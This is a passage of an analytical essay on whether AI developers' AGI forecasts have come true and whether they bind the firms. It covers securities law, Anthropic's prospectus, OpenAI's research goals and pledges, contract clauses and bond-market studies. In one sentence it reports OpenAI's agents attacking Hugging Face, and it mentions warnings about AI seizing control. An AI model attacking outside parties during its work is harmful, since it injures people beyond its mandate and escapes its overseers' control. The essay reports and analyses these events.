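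With definitions held fixed, then, the developers' dates have tended to be early. The sample is tiny. Only Musk's forecast and Amodei's two about code have clearly come due and failed, and Amodei made his two in the same breath. If developers were as likely to be too slow as too fast, two independent misses would both land on the fast side a quarter of the time. The sample is also skewed, because reporters remember bold forecasts, and because a dull one that comes true, such as OpenAI's goal of a research "intern" by 2026, gets less attention. (Altman was also the judge of that one.)

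AI companies can forecast early dates without being dishonest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work at the companies betting on them. A sincere optimist and a salesman would both give early dates, so their forecasting records don't distinguish them.

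### Outsiders mostly guessed too slow

Independent forecasters made larger errors in the opposite direction. In the best-documented case, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

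Later forecasts have erred in the same direction, with exceptions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared median survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The table adds forecasts that Todd collected. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

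| What was forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of a forecasting panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
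| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Todd |

The last row is the worst miss, by about 28 years if the September solution holds. Comparing it directly with Amodei's nine months isn't fair, since a forecast for the next half-year has little room to be decades out. Still, it came from a survey of people who had published at the field's top conferences, and Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, gave the same event only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did foresee rapid progress in mathematics, but Marcus, who had been right about Musk, called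 his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, and they probably apply to other forecasters. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new. He also misread slow starts on benchmarks where progress is exponential. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when it was a doubling and so as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

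Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, can't yet be scored on AGI because its questions about it are still open. In the four years to early 2025, its typical estimate of the wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, which is much closer to the companies' dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, in spring 2026, a paid panel of scientists, economists and forecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected the previous summer. In November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

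#### AI 2027

The best-known forecast from outside the AI companies predicted faster progress than most of the companies' own. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's contributors, explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. His median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, had already moved to 2028. Readers often took 2027 as the authors' central estimate instead.

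In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a move from 2027 to the early 2030s for autonomous coding, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. Some of the apparent delay came from comparing the old forecast's mode (its most likely year) with the new forecast's median. Longterm Wiki, summarising the forecasters' own correction, attributes this mistake to several newspapers. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had slightly shortened its timelines again.

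Todd estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so he ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. But it underestimated revenue. It projected that the leading AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Who paid for the misses?

Investors did not visibly punish Amodei. The 90% deadline passed in September 2025, and the following May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that demand was so intense it raised fears of financial shenanigans in the private markets. Nobody can know what the valuation would have been if he had said 60%, but the forecast probably mattered little next to such fast revenue growth. There is also no public sign that staff left Anthropic or xAI over a missed date.

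The forecast lost him some credibility with the press. The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot to assess it, and the answer began with "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". But these critics weren't deciding whether to fund Anthropic, and some of them softened as the technology caught up with the forecast. A forecaster loses little by being months late if the prediction then comes true. In the reputation models of the previous section, listeners stop believing a speaker who has misled them. Investors may instead have treated a somewhat early date as normal and discounted for it.

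Pessimists have also suffered little for their wrong forecasts. Todd published his own errors, which is unusual. The researchers whose median was 2054 answered as a group, so none of them is individually accountable for it. The people harmed by a forecast that is too slow are mostly those who relied on it, such as an official who put off preparing for something because the experts thought it was decades away.

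### When a wrong forecast is against the law

Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, investors who lose money can sue over a misleading statement, including some predictions, if they can show that it mattered to their decision and that the speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. In the early 1990s companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a projection failed. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for future products.

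A company can defend itself under the safe harbor in any of three ways:

- It labelled the statement as forward-looking and put meaningful cautions beside it, specific to what might go wrong.
- The statement was too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor.
- The investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Recklessness is not enough.

The protection covers only companies that already file regular public reports, so Anthropic could not have used it in March 2025. It does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, from bringing its own case. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

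Courts also dismiss suits over what they call puffery, optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "On the eve of the singularity" would very likely count as puffery. Puffery would be the natural defence for Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", because the safe harbor protects claims about the future and his was about the present.

Tesla's shareholders have tested the limits of the safe harbor. In 2017 the company said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it built fewer than 2,500 in the final quarter. The shareholders argued that "on track" described the present and that managers already knew the target was out of reach. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021). The judges reasoned that announcing any goal implies it is achievable, so "on track" added no separate claim about the present, and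 that the complaint did not show Tesla's leaders knew they would fail. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit over Tesla's claims about self-driving cars on partly similar grounds, treating its statements about future plans as protected. Altman's March 2028 goal for an automated researcher closely resembles Tesla's target. If a listed company announced that goal with proper cautions and missed it, shareholders would probably lose a suit.

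A company selling shares for the first time is more exposed. Buyers who sue over a false statement in its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC before the sale, do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Courts have limited this liability in two ways. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Older cases hold that specific warnings can protect a company from liability for an optimistic forecast in the same document. For example, the prospectus for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino expressed a belief that the casino's income would cover its debts. The income fell short and bondholders sued, but in 1993 an appeals court rejected their suit because the prospectus had also given detailed warnings.

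### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

These rules reward a company for writing many warnings and few dates, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is written that way. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

Anthropic's filing differs most visibly from its executives' own statements on loss of control. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) recalls that in September Amodei gave a window of six to 12 months for AI that might direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. The filing warns investors of a similar harm, saying that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but gives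 no date for it.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's S-1 filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern, but it gives no probability.

The contrast is sharper on recursive self-improvement. Earlier in October, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had already begun, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites an MIT Technology Review article. The filing is much more guarded than an investor who had heard Clark might have expected. The company warns in it that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development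 "until after it has occurred", a passage that Carpenter (2026) quotes with some derision in *Anthropic's IPO statement*.

Readers disagreed about whether this was candid. Nolan thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who read the document closely, argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing the danger down, with existential risk appearing only briefly and in the passive voice. Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. He also found one firmly stated expectation, that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at its core plan of having AI improve AI.

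The newsletter The State of AI described a dilemma for Anthropic's lawyers. If the filing described the danger as Anthropic's own safety staff do, it would give every plaintiff and hostile senator a signed admission. If it described the danger more mildly, it would contradict what a current research lead had said publicly under his own name. Undated, conditional warnings are a compromise. They are poor evidence of what Amodei privately expects, because a careful lawyer would delete the date from a forecast whether or not it was sincere.

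## Do forecasts bind the developers who make them?

Securities law rarely punishes a developer for a wrong forecast. If forecasts bind developers at all, they do so through something else, such as a public target, a contract, a safety policy or a payment that is due whatever happens. OpenAI and Anthropic have attached predictions or promises about AI to all of these. The table covers six cases.

| Case | Who judges the outcome | What failure costs the developer | Who can change the terms |
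|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goals of a "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 | OpenAI | Some embarrassment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research | OpenAI | Lost staff and bad press | OpenAI |
| The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI's board, then an expert panel | Nothing, though success would have paid | Both companies, together |
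| Amazon's second payment to OpenAI | Unknown | Possibly a delay to $35 billion, or its loss | Both companies, together |
| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research | Anthropic, with outside reviewers | Criticism for a late declaration | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's contracts for computing power | Its customers, by buying or not buying | Years of payments, less whatever it can cancel | Anthropic and its suppliers |

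### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced the first two goals on 28 October 2025, the same day as its corporate restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described them as the company's first official timeline for its research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quoted Altman's warning, "We may totally fail at this goal." He wrote that he published the goal anyway because the potential effects were so large that the public had an interest in knowing. The warning was fair, since nobody had built such a system. It also made missing the goal less damaging, because nobody can accuse Altman of breaking a promise when he said he might fail.

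OpenAI does seem to have organised its work around the goal. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) reported in March that the company was refocusing its research on an automated researcher, which it called its "North Star" for the next few years, and combining its work on reasoning models and agents. A company that spends its best researchers' time on a target has more at stake than one that only announces it. But OpenAI may have made the plan before announcing it, in which case the public date changed little.

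On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached the first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

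The definition is also looser than what OpenAI described in October 2025. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said then that the intern would significantly speed up human research, and Altman expected it to run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The September definition includes neither the speedup nor the scale, although OpenAI said its agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research. The definition also sets no success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in twenty would arguably qualify.

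OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, excluding unclear results. In the six months before the declaration, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November OpenAI published newer estimates, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

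A month after the declaration, agents working alone still failed at nearly two thirds of the tasks that would take a person a full working day. Whether they count as competent interns depends on what one expects of interns and how much help one allows. The trend is clearer, because success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

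The March 2028 goal is already shifting in a similar way. In 2025 The Decoder described it as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote of an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". In the same post, OpenAI said that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily something it should pursue, and that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, so it might choose not to reach the goal at all. This caution may be sincere, since in July and August, with the intern deadline weeks away, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Still, if OpenAI misses the March 2028 goal, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had failed technically or decided to be careful.

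### A promise with a number in it

OpenAI had made a more exact promise in July 2023. It set up a team, led by its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI much smarter than people under human control. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work. The plan, a precursor to the March 2028 goal, was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at great scale.

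The goal was a forecast about research, and OpenAI admitted that it might not meet it. The promise of computing power should have been easier to keep, because OpenAI controlled its own chips and could have handed them over. It should also have been easier to check, because it specified an amount and a period.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to receiving 20%.

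Altman restated the promise in August 2024, after a group of US senators had asked about it, saying that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. The original promise was for one team working on one problem, so the new version let OpenAI count any work it considered safety toward the 20%. The original was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the chips secured by mid-2023, which became a small fraction of the total as the company grew.

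Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided up its chips, so only employees could detect a breach, and the main penalty was that some of them left and spoke out. Sutskever had other reasons to leave, as he had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The penalty was evidently too small or too slow to make OpenAI keep providing the chips. The four-year period ends in July 2027.

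### The word that was worth money

Contracts should bind better than promises, since a court can enforce them. Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that attached large financial consequences to the arrival of AGI, but they changed it several times and then removed those consequences.

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from there. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate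 the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Because the systems only had to be able to generate those profits, a declaration of AGI would have rested partly on a forecast.

| Agreement | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights would not cover AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but keep a licence to models and products until 2032 |
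| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

This clause was a poor check on OpenAI's claims, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and lost nothing if AGI never came. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* noted that under the old deal Microsoft could have lost access to the technology as soon as OpenAI made its declaration. Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to dispute it.

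The terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 dealt with this by bringing in the expert panel. They also lowered the stakes of declaring AGI by guaranteeing Microsoft a licence that would outlast it. But Microsoft would still lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%. On an illustrative $50 billion of annual revenue, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year.

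In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Microsoft's 27 April announcement does not name the AGI clause. Under the terms it describes, revenue payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total, and Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive until 2032. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

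Microsoft's stated reasons were flexibility and certainty, which is unsurprising, since neither company could plan around a payment that might stop on the vote of a panel applying a disputed definition. The change also removed the only formal consequence a claim of AGI had ever carried. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, no panel had to examine the claim. Under the terms in force five months earlier, OpenAI could have made the same claim as a formal declaration, and Microsoft's lawyers would have had to take it seriously.

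### Amazon's hidden milestone

While the AGI clause was still in force, some reporters suspected that OpenAI had signed a second one. On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion later. GeekWire checked the securities filings to see what would trigger the second payment.

Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, but it must buy them in two cases. After a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is blacked out, it has five business days to pay. If OpenAI files confidentially for a stock market listing and notifies Amazon, Amazon must buy all the remaining shares within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever is later. The obligation expires on 31 December 2028, or earlier if a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement between the companies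 ends.

The filing shows only that a hidden milestone exists and that reaching it would oblige Amazon to pay quickly. The Verge and others speculated that the milestone was AGI, but it could as easily be a revenue figure, a product launch or a regulatory approval. Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a signal that the milestone was something else. Read literally, his answer denies only that the deal would end at AGI, not that AGI would trigger a payment. It makes an AGI milestone less likely but doesn't rule it out.

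Even if the milestone were AGI, OpenAI would be under limited pressure to reach it, because a stock market listing would bring in the same money. The pressure would come at the end of 2028, if OpenAI had done neither and Amazon preferred to keep its $35 billion. Either company can ask a court to enforce the deal, with damages capped at the unpaid amount, which makes this the most enforceable of the six arrangements. It is also the least informative, because the public cannot know what OpenAI has agreed to achieve.

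### When a forecast sets off the forecaster's own rules

Anthropic's expectations about its future models can have consequences for the company under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared this announcement with a document from the day before, in which Anthropic said that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. He concluded that the two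 statements could both be true, since the document concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

Counting expected progress is useful because a company that waits for clear measurements may learn too late that AI has started to speed up its own development. It also makes a short timeline burdensome for the person who holds it, which is unusual among the statements covered so far.

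The threshold appears to impose only light duties on Anthropic, mainly to explain itself and accept scrutiny. Under the policy, Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its models, and the policy sets rules on how it selects outside reviewers, when it gives them access and what their reviews contain. Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige the company to stop training. The first version of the policy, in 2023, came closer to requiring this, as Anthropic committed not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this commitment and would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

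Anthropic judges when it has met the threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If so, Anthropic's announcement came about four months late.

The share sale probably influenced the timing of the announcement. Nine days before its listing, Anthropic risked being sued if it left an important fact out of its registration statement, and crossing a threshold in its own safety policy could well count as one. Regulators could read the announcement as a warning, while investors could read it as a claim that Anthropic's research was about to go twice as fast. A company that wanted only to impress investors might have made the same statement.

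#### Who can rewrite the policy

Anthropic can revise its own safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and "a living document". Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July the company was on version 3.4, which was still current in early December (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei's November promise of a 14-day wait therefore came nearly five months after the latest version and rests only on his essay.

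Frequent revision doesn't show bad faith, because rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies that let anyone see what it changed. It also has a policy to protect staff who report breaches, which matters given how OpenAI's promise of computing power failed. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its directors, according to the cover of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz read the details as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

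Some of Anthropic's smaller commitments are better specified than OpenAI's intern goal. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders to find flaws.) It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, named the comparison it would use and stated its confidence as moderate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic assessed its own result, but it used a test it had chosen before it knew the outcome.

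### Bills that fall due anyway

Long contracts for computing power are the closest thing in AI to Fearon's sunk costs, and OpenAI has linked its contracts to the progress it expects. On the day it announced the research intern, it said it had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. Altman wrote that OpenAI was comfortable with this because it expected its models' abilities and its revenue to grow, and that it would need more confidence in both before building faster.

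Anthropic's figures are easier to examine because the company had to disclose them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives total commitments of $895.4 billion, based on the amended filing of 2 November. Totals from the original October filing vary with what they include. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (Huxiu, 2026) puts spending on computing services and leases at more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of money on hand.

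These sums are large enough to rule out some private beliefs, because a management team that expected AI to stop improving would be reckless to commit to them. But a rough calculation suggests they don't show that Amodei really expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2028.

If the $895.4 billion also falls due over eight to ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion to $112 billion a year. Computing and infrastructure cost it 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that share, it would need annual revenue of roughly $187 billion to $233 billion to pay for the contracts. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise about threefold. That would take less than a year if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, and two to three years at 12% a quarter.

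An executive who expected only good coding assistants and a growing number of customers could therefore have signed the same contracts. The commitments are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe demand will keep growing, but much weaker evidence of what they believe about AGI. The third-quarter results support this reading. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power and made an operating loss as a result, which suggests that it had signed up for too little capacity to serve its existing customers.

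Some of the money is also less firmly committed than it looks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced several of the contracts through the suppliers' own filings. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The 30 months from December 2026 would cost $37.5 billion, but Anthropic could cancel and pay only about $3.75 billion of that. A 20-year lease on a data centre campus in Kentucky is much more binding. In a third arrangement, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the chip maker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would be the first to bear much of the loss.

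Suppliers also fund the developers that buy from them. On the day Amazon promised OpenAI up to $50 billion, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over eight years. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Amazon and Microsoft have both invested in Anthropic. A supplier that owns part of its customer has a reason to renegotiate before forcing it into bankruptcy, so the penalty for an over-optimistic forecast may be smaller than the contract price. These investments also make the contracts partly the suppliers' bet on AI.

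Finally, computing power doesn't commit its owner to any particular use. For example, in August 2026 new security rules restricted experiments with OpenAI's Astra model. The share of chips going to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in a week, and researchers moved other models' work onto the spare chips, making up about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI gave up on an automated researcher, it could use the same data centres to answer ChatGPT users' questions.

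## Do investors respond to forecasts or to finished models?

OpenAI and Anthropic buy much of their computing power with investors' money. If forecasts of AGI help them raise that money, the forecasts matter even when they don't commit anyone to anything. Economists have started to measure how bond and share prices move around AI news, but the main studies use the release dates of finished models. There is much less evidence about how investors respond when a chief executive predicts the year AGI will arrive.

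### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses the yields of US Treasury bonds, which are loans to the American government, to study investors' beliefs about AI. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it to the end, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The paper uses Treasury bonds because they pay the same whatever OpenAI releases. A share price can rise because investors expect one company to earn more, whereas long-term Treasury yields reflect what they expect of the whole economy.

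MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* describes the first version of the study, which covered 15 releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and a fall of 10 raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single payment at maturity by about 2%.) The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks may explain the early start, since outside testers often see a model before the public does. METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week early.

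Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so they might have fallen around the 30 release dates by luck. Andrews and Farboodi checked this with a permutation test, which picks 30 trading days at random, with the same number in each year as in the real list, and measures how yields moved around them. The test repeats this 5,000 times. If 2% of the random lists show a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.04, because the test doubles the share to allow for rises as well as falls. A small p-value means luck is an unlikely explanation, provided that release dates within a year are as good as random.

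They also sorted the releases by whether the typical Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later around the time of release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The table gives the permutation test's p-values for Treasuries and inflation-protected bonds together, corrected for the number of maturities tested.

| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
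|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 where the AGI date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 where the AGI date moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The fall in yields is therefore clearest close to the release date and for releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner. Across all 30 releases, the claim that yields stayed down for six weeks depends on the wider window, where chance could plausibly explain the result.

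A second test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for developers rushing out a model because a rival has just released one. The results are weaker, with a p-value of 0.030 for the 17 releases in the narrow window and 0.120 in the wide one. Dropping any single release changes little, but dropping some combinations of two or three removes the statistical significance.

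### Yields moved in the wrong direction

Simple theory predicts that good news about AI should raise yields. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect to be dead in 20 years also have less reason to save. In a standard version of the model, the yield after inflation is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *p* − *u*

Here *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *p* is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings pointless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, and *u* grows with uncertainty about future consumption. If *γ* is 2, investors who raise their growth forecast by one percentage point should demand yields two points higher.

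Yields fell instead, which Andrews told MIT Sloan was "very, very surprising." Taken literally, the model implies that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in expected growth add up to 1.47 points a year, about three quarters of the growth in an economy that grows by 2% a year. Investors seem unlikely to have become so pessimistic while they were investing heavily in AI, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

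A fall in *p* also can't fully explain the price changes. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone should move their prices by the same percentage, but ordinary long-term Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected ones.

Other economists have offered explanations that are consistent with investors being optimistic about growth. One is that AI's gains go to shareholders, while the people who hold safe bonds expect their wages to suffer and so save more. Another is that rich households save a larger share of their wealth, so if good AI news makes them richer, more money goes into safe assets. A third is that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the government less likely to default. The price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases, which is some evidence against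 the third explanation.

None of these explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" releases weren't bad news. On a separate Metaculus question about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points even around the 13 releases that pushed the AGI date back, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

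The pattern looks different again when the sample includes open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 closed releases and 23 open ones up to August 2025. The yield on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases but rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

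Metaculus dates for AGI moved in much the same way around open and closed model releases, yet bond yields moved in opposite directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that bond investors are tracking the approach of AGI. They may care less about how soon powerful AI arrives than about who will own it. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields responded to releases that brought the AGI date forward and those that pushed it back. The two results may be compatible, because he pooled open and closed models in that comparison and their opposite effects could have cancelled out. When he separated them, closed releases that brought the date forward seemed to lower yields more than those that pushed it back, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

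### Shares around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi found little reaction in share prices to the 30 releases they studied. The S&P 500 index and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, mostly moved around those releases as they did around random dates.

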